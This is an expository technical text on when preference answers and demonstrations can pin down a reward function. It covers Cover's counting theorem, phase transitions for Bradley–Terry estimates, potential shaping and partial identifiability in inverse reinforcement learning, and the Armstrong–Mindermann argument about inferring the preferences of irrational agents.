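A linear reward with weights w fits an answer if w · x is positive when the person picks the first option and negative when the person picks the second, where x is again the difference between the two options' features. Some w fits every answer if and only if the data are *linearly separable*, meaning that a flat boundary through the origin separates the questions answered "first" from those answered "second".

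Suppose the tenant answers by tossing a coin. Cover (1965), in *Geometrical and Statistical Properties of Systems of Linear Inequalities*, counted the patterns of answers that a linear rule can produce. The count implies that some reward with d weights fits m coin-flip answers with probability

[C(m − 1, 0) + C(m − 1, 1) + … + C(m − 1, d − 1)] / 2^(m−1),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. This is also the chance that m − 1 coin tosses give fewer than d heads. It doesn't depend on how the learner picks the questions, as long as no d of them are linearly dependent.

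The formula comes from counting regions in the space of weights. Each question cuts this space in two along a plane through the origin. Rewards in the same region give the same answers, and rewards in different regions differ on at least one answer, so the number of regions is the number of answer patterns that some reward fits. With two features, the planes are lines through the origin. Five lines make ten regions, so rewards can fit only ten of the 32 possible patterns of five answers. In higher dimensions, a new plane splits every region it passes through. The number of regions it splits equals the number of pieces into which the old planes cut it. Those pieces can be counted the same way, because the new plane has one dimension fewer. Repeating this count gives the sum in the formula.

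When there are no more answers than features, some reward fits any set of answers. The chance that some reward fits every answer is exactly one half at two answers per feature. With 100 features, it is about 93% at 180 answers, 50% at 200 and 9% at 220. The bell-curve approximation in NYU's *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* shows that the threshold is sharp, because the width of the transition grows only as the square root of the number of features. The chance falls from 90% to 10% over 36 answers with 100 features (18% of the threshold) and over about 360 with 10,000 features (1.8%).

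A perfect fit is therefore poor evidence that a learner has found a real objective, unless there are clearly more than two answers per feature. With 100 features, the chance that some reward fits every answer is more than 99.99% for 150 answers chosen by coin flip, but only about three in a billion for 300.

### Answers that carry some signal

Most people's answers are better than coin flips. Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, found the threshold for answers that follow the Bradley–Terry formula. They assumed Gaussian features, which can be correlated as long as none is exactly redundant. The threshold depends on the signal strength γ, the standard deviation of the true difference in reward between two options.

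Let X be a standard Gaussian variable, so that γX is the true difference in reward, and let Y be the answer, which is +1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−γX)) and −1 otherwise. Let V = YX, and let Z be another standard Gaussian variable, independent of V. Candès and Sur define

h(γ) = min over t of E[max(tV − Z, 0)²].

As the problem grows, the probability of a perfect fit tends to one with fewer than 1/h(γ) answers per feature and to zero with more. If the answers are coin flips, γ is zero and tV − Z is symmetric around zero, so the mean square of its positive part is half the full mean square, or (t² + 1)/2. This is smallest at t = 0, so h(0) = 1/2 and the threshold is two answers per feature, which matches Cover's result.

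Roughly, t controls how much a fit relies on the true reward. The true reward already agrees with most answers, and the fit has to use the other directions in weight space, which carry no information about the answers, to accommodate the mistakes. A stronger signal leaves fewer mistakes to accommodate, so perfect fits last longer. Solving the formula numerically gives these thresholds:

| Standard deviation of the true reward difference | Answers that go against the true reward | Answers per feature at which perfect fits disappear |
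|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2.00 |
| 1 | 33% | 2.28 |
| 3 | 16% | 3.67 |
| 10 | 5% | about 10 |

As the noise goes to zero, the threshold goes to infinity, in line with the fact that error-free answers never empty the consistent set.

Candès and Sur also proved that the transition is narrow. Its width, measured in features per answer, is at most of order 1/√m for m answers. Their simulations with 4,000 answers closely matched the predicted boundary. One set of simulations can represent a person who ignores the features and picks the option shown first 90% of the time, and a learner that fits both the weights and a bias towards the first option. The predicted threshold for this case is 3.9 answers per feature. A perfect fit existed in every simulation run below about 3.6 answers per feature and in none above about 4.2.

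The result doesn't depend on the exact noise model. Tang and Ye (2020) proved a similar transition for several other noise curves, and for some features with heavier tails than a Gaussian, in *The Existence of Maximum Likelihood Estimate*. They warn that the formula may fail for very heavy tails, such as log-normal.

### Why a finite estimate needs contradictions

A Bradley–Terry learner often looks for the *maximum-likelihood estimate*, the reward under which the observed answers are most probable. This estimate doesn't exist if some reward fits every answer.

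Suppose the tenant chooses between two flats in each of three comparisons. The flats in each pair are identical except that one costs $100 a month less, and the tenant picks the cheaper one each time. If w is the value of saving $100 a month, the probability of these answers is 1/(1 + e^(−w))³. This probability rises towards 100% as w grows, from 39% at w = 1 to 86% at w = 3 and 99.99% at w = 10, so no finite w is best. If the tenant then picks the more expensive flat in a fourth comparison, large values of w make that answer very improbable. The best estimate of w is now ln 3, or about 1.1, which gives the cheaper flat a 75% chance of being picked.

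The same thing happens with many features. If w fits every answer, doubling w makes every answer more probable, so the likelihood has no maximum. If every direction in weight space contradicts at least one answer, going far enough in any direction makes the data less probable, so the likelihood has a maximum at some finite w. With Gaussian features, one of these two cases holds with probability one. A finite estimate therefore starts to exist at the same threshold where perfect fits disappear.

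Error-free comparisons reveal only the direction of the weights. The frequency of mistakes also reveals their scale, that is, how large the differences in reward are compared with the noise.

Penalising large weights or starting from a prior distribution keeps the estimate finite on both sides of the threshold, but below it the estimate's overall scale depends heavily on the penalty or prior. Koriyama and Bellec (2025), in *Phase transitions for the existence of unregularized M-estimators in single index models*, showed that the equations describing the behaviour of unpenalised estimates have a solution exactly when the number of answers per feature exceeds the threshold.

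### Weights of +1 or −1

If every weight must be +1 or −1, there are only 2^d candidates, and coin-flip answers eliminate all of them sooner. Each answer halves the expected number of surviving candidates, so that number falls to one at one answer per weight. The actual threshold is lower, at about 0.833 answers per weight. The average is misleading because rare sets of questions leave enormous numbers of survivors, as also happens in random 3-SAT. With 1,000 weights and 900 answers, the expected number of perfect fits is about 10^30, but there are almost never any.

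Krauth and Mézard predicted the value in 1989 with the replica method. *Uniqueness of RS Saddle Point for Ising Perceptron* (Nakajima, 2025) recounts the later attempts to prove it. Ding and Sun showed that, at any ratio below 0.833, the probability of a perfect fit stays above some positive level as the problem grows. Nakajima and Sun separately proved that the transition is sharp, which implies that this probability is nearly one. Huang showed that perfect fits almost never exist above 0.833. Both Ding and Sun's proof and Huang's relied on inequalities that had been checked only with ordinary floating-point arithmetic, which doesn't control rounding errors.

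In July 2026, Shmalo's *The storage capacity of the Ising perceptron* proved the two remaining inequalities with interval arithmetic, in which the computer keeps a guaranteed range for every number. Huang's inequality, the harder of the two, required a function of two variables never to be positive on an infinite plane, although the function comes arbitrarily close to zero far from the centre. Shmalo changed coordinates to turn the plane into a bounded region that a computer could check piece by piece, and used a separate argument near the point where the function equals zero. The threshold is 0.8330786 to seven decimal places.

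An objective with 1,000 weights can usually fit random answers perfectly up to about 833 answers if each weight must be +1 or −1, and up to about 2,000 if the weights can be any real number. A perfect fit is therefore much stronger evidence that the answers aren't random when the weights are known to be restricted.

### Scores assigned item by item

A learner can also give each item its own score, without using any features. Chess ratings work this way, and a letting agency could likewise rate n flats.

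Some set of scores fits every answer unless the answers contain a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. Suppose the agency compares random pairs of flats, each pair at most once, and the answers are coin flips. If there are c comparisons per flat, with c below one, the expected number of cycles of length k is about c^k/k. For many flats, the probability of having no cycles is then about

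(1 − c) · e^(c + c²/2).

The probability that some objective fits every answer is 93% at half a comparison per flat, 61% at 0.8 and 20% at 0.95, and it falls to zero at one. The change is gradual even with a very large number of flats, because short cycles are small local structures, like the triangles in a random graph. Cover's formula, which would predict a sharp change near two comparisons per flat, doesn't apply because each question involves only two scores, so many sets of questions are linearly dependent.

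A finite maximum-likelihood estimate takes longer to appear. If one flat has won all its comparisons, raising its score always makes the data more probable. The same is true of a group of flats that has never lost to a flat outside it. Zermelo in 1929 and Ford in 1957 proved that a unique finite estimate exists exactly when no such group remains. In *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE*, Bong and Rinaldo (2022) state the condition as requiring that, however one divides the items into two groups, some item in each group has beaten an item in the other.

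A finite estimate requires the comparisons to connect all the items, which random comparisons do once there are about (n/2) · ln n of them. It also requires that, however the items are split into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other. With coin-flip answers, this takes about n · ln n comparisons, twice as many. The last obstacle is usually a single item that has not yet won or not yet lost, much as a single isolated point is usually the last obstacle to connecting a random graph. For 1,000 flats, connecting them takes about 3,500 comparisons and a finite estimate takes about 6,900, while perfect fits disappear by 1,000. Between about 1,000 and 6,900 comparisons, the agency has neither a perfect fit nor a finite estimate.

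Large differences in quality further increase the number of comparisons needed for a finite estimate, because weak items seldom win. Bong and Rinaldo derived a sufficient condition for the estimate to be finite, which accounts for both these differences and the pattern of comparisons. If the agency compares every pair of n flats equally often, the condition can hold even as the odds that the best flat beats the worst grow with n, provided those odds stay well below n/ln n.

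A finite estimate can still be inaccurate. In October 2026, Han, Luo and Xu proved in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* that, for random comparisons of n items, the largest error in any pair's estimated score difference tends to zero if np grows faster than (ln n)², where p is the smallest probability of comparing any pair. This is only a factor of about ln n above what it takes to connect the items. The true scores must stay within a fixed range, but some pairs may be far more likely to be compared than others, which earlier theorems restricted.

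For designs that are not random, Han and colleagues treat the comparisons as an electrical network in which each comparison is a one-ohm resistor. The error for a pair of items has two parts. The first depends on the *effective resistance* between the two items. Comparing the same pair ten times puts ten resistors in parallel, with a resistance of 0.1 ohms. If A and C are linked only through one comparison each with B, the two resistors are in series, with a resistance of two ohms. The second part depends on how close the whole network is to splitting into separate pieces, so the estimated difference between two popular flats can stay inaccurate despite extra comparisons between them if the rest of the network is poorly connected.

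### What shrinks once no reward fits

When no reward fits every answer, a learner can describe its remaining uncertainty with a posterior distribution, which weights each reward by its prior probability and by how probable it makes the answers. It can also use a confidence region, a set of rewards calculated to contain the true one in, say, 95% of repeated experiments. A contradictory answer doesn't make either of them empty. A new answer can temporarily increase the remaining uncertainty, but more answers reduce it on average.

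Noise makes learning the objective considerably slower. Without noise, one contradiction eliminates a candidate, and for a fixed number of features the error shrinks like 1/m after m answers, as in the perceptron with continuous weights. With noise, a slightly wrong reward only makes the observed answers slightly less probable. Suppose two options are equally good, but a candidate puts their difference in reward at ε. Each answer then lowers the logarithm of the candidate's odds relative to the true reward by only about ε²/8 on average. For ε = 0.1, it takes about 800 answers to cut those odds by a factor of e, or about 2.7. Because the evidence per answer is proportional to ε², the candidates that remain plausible after m answers have errors of order 1/√m. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many answers, compared with twice as many without noise.

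Han and colleagues show how to calculate such intervals for scores. Under a somewhat stronger condition on the network, the estimated difference between two chosen items has an approximately Gaussian error. The variance of this error is the effective resistance between the two items when each comparison is weighted by p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the first item in that comparison wins. Comparisons with a near-certain outcome therefore do little to reduce the variance. For two equally good flats that each take part in 100 comparisons with similar flats in a well-connected network, the variance is about 0.08, so the 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 0.55. If the estimated difference is zero, the interval for the chance that a person prefers the first flat is 37% to 63%. With 400 comparisons each, it is 43% to 57%.

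If there are finitely many candidates and they predict different choice probabilities, ε can't be arbitrarily small, and the odds against every wrong candidate grow exponentially with the number of answers. Noisy answers can therefore pin down a discrete objective for practical purposes, but without the certainty that error-free answers eventually provide.

### Does a slightly wrong noise model cause a jump?

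All of this assumes the noise model is right. In *The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Hong Kong, Guo (2026) claims that even a tiny departure from the Bradley–Terry model makes the number of comparisons needed jump discontinuously.

The task is to rank n items whose rewards differ by at least Δ. The departure γ is the largest gap, over all pairs, between the true choice probability and the probability under the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model. When γ is zero, n · log n/Δ² comparisons of random pairs are necessary and sufficient, up to a constant factor. For any positive γ, the theorem gives a lower bound of order n²/γ² and an upper bound of order n² · log n/γ² on the number needed. Guo estimates that γ is between 0.06 and 0.14 for human annotators, which would put real preference learning on the side of the jump that requires more comparisons.

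Strangely, the claimed lower bound falls as the model gets worse. In Guo's example of 500 items with Δ = 0.008, leaving out unknown constants, the Bradley–Terry formula gives 49 million comparisons and the lower bound at γ = 0.1 gives 25 million, so the supposed jump would be a drop.

The proof doesn't establish the lower bound either. The appendix considers two items where the true probability of preferring the first is 0.5 + γ, but the model predicts 0.5. Each comparison provides about 2γ² nats of information, and a standard inequality implies that the learner needs at least log n/(4γ²) comparisons. Guo equates this with n²/γ² by assuming Δ = 1/n, but Δ doesn't appear in the expression, so the substitution cannot produce the factor n². With 500 items and γ = 0.1, the derivation supports a minimum of about 155 comparisons, while n²/γ² is 25 million.

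A shorter proof in the main text instead uses comparisons that an adversary has made uninformative. Even if all its steps are correct, its inequalities give a bound proportional to n²γ²/Δ², which goes smoothly to zero as γ does and so does not establish a jump.

The upper bound comes from a round-robin tournament that compares every pair about log n/γ² times. This works without the Bradley–Terry model if every true choice probability is at least about γ away from 50%. The thesis therefore compares how many answers two methods need, one that combines all the answers through shared scores and one that tests each pair separately. The second method can need many more, but that doesn't show that every method does when the model is slightly wrong.

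The number of comparisons needed does not jump at γ = Δ/n, where Guo's appendix places the discontinuity. The appendix keeps the Bradley–Terry rate, N = n · ln n/Δ², for γ below that value. If choice probabilities are not too far from 50%, changing each by at most γ changes any method's chance of success on N comparisons by at most about γ√(2N). At the Bradley–Terry rate and γ = Δ/n, this bound is √(2 · ln n/n), which is about 4% for 10,000 items and tends to zero as n grows. A method that ranks the items correctly under the exact model therefore still does so just above the supposed threshold, with the same number of comparisons.

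In Guo's experiments, the number of comparisons needed rose sharply between γ = 0 and γ = 0.01, from 1,847 to 15,329 with 100 items and from 19,412 to 387,241 with 500 items. These figures describe particular training methods, not the best possible one. Guo acknowledges that measurements at positive γ can't confirm a discontinuity at zero. At γ = 0.01 and n = 100, n²/γ² is 100 million, so the measured 15,329 comparisons would match the claimed rate only if the unknown constant were about 0.00015.

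## What ambiguity in a reward survives unlimited data?

In most of the models so far, unlimited answers would reveal everything about the objective except perhaps its scale. Rewards for decisions over time often remain much more ambiguous. Very different rewards can lead to exactly the same behaviour, and then no number of demonstrations can separate them. The consistent set stops shrinking while it still contains many rewards, which is called *partial identifiability*.

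### Many rewards behind one behaviour

In inverse reinforcement learning, the learner knows the states, the actions and where each action leads, but not the reward the expert is maximising. Researchers were asking whether behaviour reveals the reward before the field had this name. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) recount in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that Kalman asked in 1964 whether optimal behaviour reveals the coefficients of a quadratic cost, and that economists took up similar questions in the 1970s.

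Ng and Russell formulated the modern problem in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, and found that any given behaviour is optimal under a large set of rewards. The set always includes the zero reward, as in the earlier grid example. It also includes a reward that gives one point for doing whatever the expert does and nothing for anything else. This reward fits the demonstrations perfectly but doesn't show what the expert was trying to achieve.

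Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward under which the expert outperforms other policies by the widest margin, which a computer can find efficiently. This rule gives the learner a usable reward, but the demonstrations fit the other consistent rewards just as well.

### Moving reward along the route

Suppose the commuter can drive to the office over a bridge or through a tunnel. Reaching the bridge costs $3 and getting from there to the office costs $2. For the tunnel, the same two legs cost $1 and $6. The commuter takes the bridge, which is $2 cheaper overall.

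Suppose instead that the commuter enjoys the drive to the bridge as much as being paid $1, but finds the rest of that route as bad as paying $6. The total cost is still $5, so the commuter still takes the bridge. The only difference between the two rewards is that the second moves $4 of cost from the first leg to the second leg.

*Potential shaping* is the general form of this change. Give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and define a new reward for moving from s to s′ by action a:

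R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. In the example, γ is one, the bridge has a potential of 4 and all other places have a potential of zero.

To see why optimal behaviour stays the same, add up the extra terms along a trajectory s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀). The second adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), because of discounting. The two terms in Φ(s₁) cancel, as do the terms for every later state in between. After n steps, what remains is

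γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

If γ is less than one, the first term vanishes as n grows. If the task ends, this term vanishes because the final state has zero potential by convention. Every trajectory that starts at s₀ therefore loses the same amount, Φ(s₀), so the best course of action from that state doesn't change.

Ng, Harada and Russell published this result in 1999, in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. They also proved that, apart from multiplying the reward by a positive number, shaping is the only change that is certain to preserve optimal behaviour when the environment is unknown. In a particular environment, many other changes may preserve it too.

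### Forty unknowns and thirty constraints

How much ambiguity this leaves is easiest to count for an expert who is slightly random. An *entropy-regularised* expert maximises reward plus a bonus for unpredictability, weighted by a number λ. Such an expert takes every action sometimes, and better actions more often. The probability of action a in state s is

π(a|s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/λ).

Here Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a and continuing in the same manner, and V(s) is the value of being in state s, both including the bonus. Since Q(s, a) is the immediate reward f(s, a) plus the discounted value of the next state, taking logarithms gives

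f(s, a) = λ ln π(a|s) + V(s) − γ · E[V(s′)],

where E[V(s′)] is the average value of the next state. Unlimited demonstrations reveal π and where each action leads. They don't reveal V. Cao and colleagues proved that any choice of V is possible: whatever numbers one assigns to the states, the formula produces a reward under which exactly the observed behaviour is optimal. The terms in V have the same form as potential shaping, with the opposite sign.

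In an environment with 10 states and 4 actions, the reward consists of 40 unknown numbers, one for each action in each state. The policy has four probabilities in each state, but they must add up to one, so it supplies three independent constraints per state, or 30 in total. This leaves 10 free dimensions, which correspond to the 10 unknown values V(s) and remain free however many demonstrations are collected.

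One of the ten dimensions is harmless in this setting because it only adds the same constant to every reward. The other nine determine when the expert receives the reward. If λ is one and the expert takes action a three times as often as action b, a is better by ln 3, or about 1.1, in the long run. The learner can't infer how much of that advantage is immediate and how much comes later. If λ is also unknown, the reward's scale is normally an eleventh free dimension.

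The number of free dimensions depends on which rewards the designer allows. Skalse and colleagues let the reward depend on the next state as well, which makes 400 unknowns. The policy still supplies only 30 constraints, so 370 dimensions remain. But a reward that is linear in at most 30 known features usually has no free dimensions if λ is known, because no combination of the features has the same effect as a potential. For example, the commuter's reward depended only on time and money, so it couldn't include enjoyment of one leg of a route. The learners in earlier sections could single out an objective partly because their designers had ruled out such rewards.

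*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to environments with continuous states and actions, where the reward is still identifiable only up to shaping and changes to its values in situations that the expert never reaches. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) adds a normalisation to select one reward, because shaping does not change the likelihood of the demonstrations. Two learners with different normalisations would return different rewards that fit equally well, and more data would not bring those rewards closer together.

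### How fast the set reaches its final size

An expert who never errs reveals less about the reward than a noisy one. If each state has a single best action, a small enough change to any of the 40 rewards leaves those actions best, so the set of reward functions consistent with the expert's behaviour keeps all 40 dimensions. The set does become much smaller. With 4 actions in each of 10 states, there are 4^10, or 1,048,576, possible policies, and a reward function drawn at random makes one of them optimal. The average policy is therefore optimal under about one reward function in a million.

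Seeing the expert's action in a new state eliminates three quarters of the remaining rewards on average, while seeing it again in the same state eliminates none. If the states are chosen at random, the learner needs about 29 observations on average to cover all ten, and further observations don't eliminate any more rewards.

For a large number of states n, the set of rewards consistent with the data stops shrinking after about n · ln n observations. This threshold is sharp for the same reason that the threshold for connectedness in a random graph is. At that point, only the best action in each state is certain. Even after a million-fold reduction, the set still includes rewards that disagree about nearly everything else.

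With an entropy-regularised expert, the learner progresses gradually. It estimates each action's probability by counting how often the expert takes that action. If all four actions are equally likely, the standard error of ln π after m visits to a state is about √(3/m). Reducing the error to 0.1 takes 300 visits per state, or 3,000 observations across ten states. With n states, k equally likely actions and equally frequent visits, an error of ε takes about n(k − 1)/ε² observations, which is the number of constraints divided by ε². Rare actions take longer to estimate. If the expert takes an action 1% of the time, an error of 0.1 requires about 9,900 visits to that state.

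If the learner also has to estimate where actions lead, that error shrinks at the same rate, in proportion to one over the square root of the number of observations. More observations don't reduce the uncertainty about V. If the learner started with a prior distribution over rewards, its posterior would narrow in 30 directions and keep the prior's relative weights in the other ten.

Any threshold in such a problem must therefore be for identifying the class of equivalent rewards that contains the true one. That class may become identifiable abruptly or gradually as data accumulate, but no amount of data can reveal which reward within it is the true one.

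### What other kinds of feedback leave open

Skalse and colleagues worked out which changes to a reward each common type of feedback can't detect, assuming unlimited data from a fixed environment.

| Feedback | What stays undetermined |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations by an optimal expert who uses every optimal action | Everything except which actions are optimal in the states the expert visits |
| Demonstrations by a noisily rational expert | Potential shaping; how an action's average reward is divided among its possible outcomes; rewards in unreachable situations |
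| Bradley–Terry comparisons of any two stretches of behaviour | Only the rewards of impossible transitions |
| Bradley–Terry comparisons of complete trajectories | Potential shaping with equal potential at all starting states; rewards in unreachable situations |
| Error-free comparisons of any two stretches of behaviour | At least the scale and the rewards of impossible transitions; in some environments, much more |
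| Error-free choices between lotteries over complete trajectories | As for Bradley–Terry comparisons of complete trajectories, and also the scale |

Whether the zero reward survives depends on what the learner assumes about the expert. Every action is optimal under the zero reward, so an expert known to use every optimal action would take all of them, and demonstrations can rule the zero reward out if some actions never appear. A noisily rational expert with zero reward would choose uniformly at random, so demonstrations can also rule it out if the choices aren't uniform. An ordinary optimal expert may use only one of several optimal actions, so the zero reward remains possible.

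Noisy comparisons reveal more than error-free ones because, as with linear rewards, the frequency of mistakes shows how large the differences in reward are. An example from Knox and colleagues shows why these sizes can matter. A person can play safe for a reward of 0 or take a gamble that loses 10 half the time and wins r the other half. For every positive r, error-free comparisons of outcomes rank a win above safety and safety above a loss. But the gamble is worth taking only if r exceeds 10. If the true value is 11, a candidate reward with r = 9 will fit any number of error-free answers and still lead to the wrong choice.

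One error-free answer about whether the person would take the gamble settles the matter. A learner relying on noise instead would need tens of thousands of answers to tell an r of 9 from an r of 11. The Bradley–Terry model predicts that the person will mistakenly choose safety over a win about once in 8,100 answers if r is 9 and about once in 60,000 if r is 11, so even a few careless slips would hide the difference. Skalse and colleagues caution that their results for noisy comparisons depend heavily on the exact form of the noise.

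### When the ambiguity is harmless

Skalse and colleagues count ambiguity as harmless when every reward that fits the data gives the same result in the intended use. Nearly all the feedback in the table leaves only harmless ambiguity if the reward is used to compute an optimal policy for the environment where the learner gathered the data. Potential shaping can't change the best action, so the ten free dimensions don't matter. The exception is error-free comparisons, because of cases like the gamble.

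A change in the environment can make the same ambiguity serious. Suppose the commuter is late half the time when taking one road. Leaving shaping aside, the commuter's choices reveal only the average reward of taking that road, say −4. Perhaps being on time is worth 0 and being late −8, or both are worth −4. If roadworks raise the chance of being late to 90%, the average falls to −7.2 in the first case and stays at −4 in the second. Other pairs of values that fit the original average could make the new average any number.

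Skalse and colleagues proved this in general. Wherever the new environment's transition probabilities differ from the old ones, a learned reward that fits the old data perfectly can still assign the actions any values. The theorem is this strong because it allows rewards of any size that depend on the next state. If the reward depended only on the state and action, the roadworks example could not arise in this form, although shaping might still cause problems. Feedback from several environments can remove some of the ambiguity.

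The test gives only a yes or a no, and Lazzati and Metelli object that a failure may be too small to matter. They instead measure the worst-case loss, which was 50 cents for the $6.50 toll road, and call it the *uninformativeness* of the feedback for that use. With unlimited data, this loss can level off at zero for one use and at a large value for another.

Lazzati and Metelli also criticise most existing methods for picking an arbitrary reward from the consistent set and treating it as the true one, without estimating the possible loss. The safest estimate may not belong to the set. Suppose only two candidate rewards remain, one for a tenant who cares only about the garden and one for a tenant who cares only about the view. If the aim is to estimate the weights, giving half the weight to each feature minimises the largest possible error, although that estimate matches neither candidate.

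### Summed reward or regret?

The table suggests that Bradley–Terry comparisons of short stretches of behaviour reveal almost the whole reward, but Knox and colleagues show that comparisons based on summed reward can miss something essential. The results differ because Skalse and colleagues allow comparisons between stretches of different lengths, even between one step and none, while Knox and colleagues assume equal lengths, as is usual in practice.

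When the compared trajectories have equal lengths and rewards aren't discounted, adding a constant to the reward of every step changes both sums by the same amount. The choice probabilities stay the same, so even unlimited comparisons can't reveal the constant. But the constant can change the best policy if the task ends at a goal. In a maze where each step has a reward of −1, the best policy is to leave as soon as possible. Adding 2 to the reward of every step makes it +1, and the best policy is then never to leave.

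Knox and colleagues report that this problem was dramatic in their experiments. It may also partly explain why researchers often give every episode the same length, since the constant then makes no difference.

The discount factor can also remain unknown. When each stretch is a single step, as in the best-known applications to language models, the answers depend only on immediate rewards and don't reveal how much the person cares about later ones. A learner that doesn't already know the discount factor has to guess it, and the policy it chooses may depend on the guess.

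*Regret* avoids these problems. The regret of one step is V*(s) − Q*(s, a), where V*(s) is the best achievable expected return from state s and Q*(s, a) is the best achievable after taking action a there. The regret of a stretch of behaviour is the sum over its steps. It is zero if every action was optimal and positive otherwise. In the maze, two stretches each take two steps and lose two points, but a person who answers by regret prefers the one that heads for the exit.

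Unlimited comparisons based on regret reveal the full set of optimal policies. They rank all stretches of behaviour with a given length by regret. Those at the top have zero regret, so they contain exactly the optimal actions. This proof works with or without noise, and also if the discount factor is unknown.

Regret doesn't identify a single reward either. Shaping lowers V*(s) and Q*(s, a) by the same amount, Φ(s), so the regret, V*(s) − Q*(s, a), stays the same. In the example with 10 states and 4 actions, regret-based comparisons with Bradley–Terry noise leave the same ten dimensions free as the noisy expert does, and all ten are harmless in that environment. Noisy comparisons of single steps by summed reward leave only the constant free, but in a maze, changing the constant can reverse the whole task. The number of free dimensions is a poor measure of how much the ambiguity matters.

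People may not answer in the most informative way. Knox and colleagues collected comparisons from online workers for a simulated delivery task on a grid. The regret model predicted the answers better than the summed-reward model did, and learning with it led to better policies. The regret model assumes that evaluators can recognise good decisions. This task was simple enough for the workers to do so, but Knox and colleagues expect the assumption to hold less well where people lack expertise.

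### Learning from people who choose badly

Real demonstrators are rarely optimal. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the learner has several imperfect demonstrators and an upper limit on how far each falls short of the best possible return. A reward is consistent with a demonstrator if the demonstrator's shortfall under that reward stays within the limit. The consistent set is again the intersection, here of the sets for each demonstrator.

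Bad choices can be informative if the learner knows a limit on how much each mistake cost. Suppose two drivers both value a minute at v = $0.35, and both choose wrongly. One refuses to pay $4 to save 20 minutes, a mistake that costs $3. The other pays $9 to save 20 minutes, which wastes $2. If the learner knows that the first mistake cost at most $4, then 20v − 4 ≤ 4, so v is at most $0.40. If it knows that the second cost at most $3, then 9 − 20v ≤ 3, so v is at least $0.30. Together, the two bad choices give the same interval as the commuter's good one did. If the limits were exactly $3 and $2, v would have to be $0.35.

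Kim and colleagues proved a general version of this. If the demonstrators cover enough different behaviour and the limits are close to the demonstrators' true shortfalls, the learner can come close to the set of rewards that an optimal demonstrator would have revealed, even if no demonstrator is nearly optimal. Finitely many demonstrators are enough for any fixed positive error. They also proved a bound for when some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally. They constructed cases where this bound is arbitrarily small but two standard types of method, one based on maximum entropy and the other on ranking demonstrators, still learn a badly wrong reward.

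They also give a condition that guarantees a new demonstrator will shrink the set. They scale rewards to add up to one over all state–action pairs. The new demonstrator's limit must then be below α/z, where z is the number of pairs that earlier demonstrators visited and α is the share of discounted time that the new one spends on other pairs. If earlier demonstrators visited 20 of 40 pairs and α is 10%, the limit must be below 0.005 per step, a fifth of the average reward of 0.025. This condition is demanding, but a new demonstrator can shrink the set without meeting it.

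If a driver wasted more than the limit the learner assumes, the intersection may exclude the true reward. Setting the limits too high avoids this but leaves a larger set of rewards. A reward that is equal everywhere also survives any number of demonstrators, because nobody can fall short under it. Kim and colleagues therefore need further rules to choose a useful reward from the set.

### When nobody knows how rational the person is

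So far, we have assumed that the learner knows, at least within limits, how the person's behaviour relates to the reward. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) argue that no realistic model of this relationship can be fully accurate. For example, most methods assume that people discount the future at a constant rate, but behavioural research suggests that their discount rate falls for more distant rewards. Skalse and Abate derive exact conditions for how far behaviour can depart from the standard models before a learner draws faulty conclusions.

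*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) covers the case where the learner assumes nothing about the person's rationality. The paper splits a person into a reward and a *planner*, a rule that turns any reward into behaviour and contains all of the person's competence and biases. Even if the learner knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, it still has to work out which planner and reward produced that behaviour.

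Many such explanations fit the commuter's choice of the 40-minute route. The commuter may value a minute at $0.35 and plan well, or may want nothing and follow a fixed habit. The commuter may also want the worst possible trip but always pick the option that least satisfies that desire. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that every reward is compatible with every behaviour, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce the observed behaviour.

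This ambiguity is worse than the ambiguity from reward shaping. Observing the person in more environments doesn't remove it, because the alternative planners can match the behaviour there too. Asking the person directly doesn't either, because answers are also behaviour. An earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues implies that, for any policy the learner adopts, its loss under some compatible reward is at least half the worst possible loss.

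A natural response is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that generates both. Any compatible pair generates the behaviour, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. But three useless pairs are hardly more complex than the behaviour:

- a planner that ignores the reward, with a reward of zero
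- a planner that maximises the immediate reward, with a reward for doing whatever the person does
- a planner that minimises the immediate reward, with a penalty for doing whatever the person does

A few extra lines of code turn the behaviour into any of these, so all three are among the simplest explanations in any reasonable programming language. The behaviour also fits a reversed version of the true pair, in which the person wants the opposite and the planner pursues the opposite of whatever reward it is given. Reversing both takes only a few more symbols, so simplicity hardly distinguishes a person's values from their exact opposite.

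Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, but do not prove, that the true pair is considerably more complex than the useless ones. They give three reasons. A sensible account of a person must specify the size of every bias and explain, for example, why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Judgements about what is rational vary between cultures and even within one person. And centuries of work on human rationality have produced no simple method for separating wants from mistakes.

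These reasons show that the true pair is complex, but they don't establish the conjecture, because human behaviour is also complex and the conjecture depends on which is more complex. Since behaviour comes from a brain, the shortest program that generates it might well represent what the person wants and how the person plans. A useless pair built from the behaviour would then have to contain that program and a little more, making it slightly longer than the true pair.

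One could also object that the same argument would show that simplicity is no guide in physics, a conclusion few people draw. Physicists explain events by laws and initial conditions, and there too a useless explanation is always available, in which the initial conditions contain the entire history of the world and the laws add nothing.

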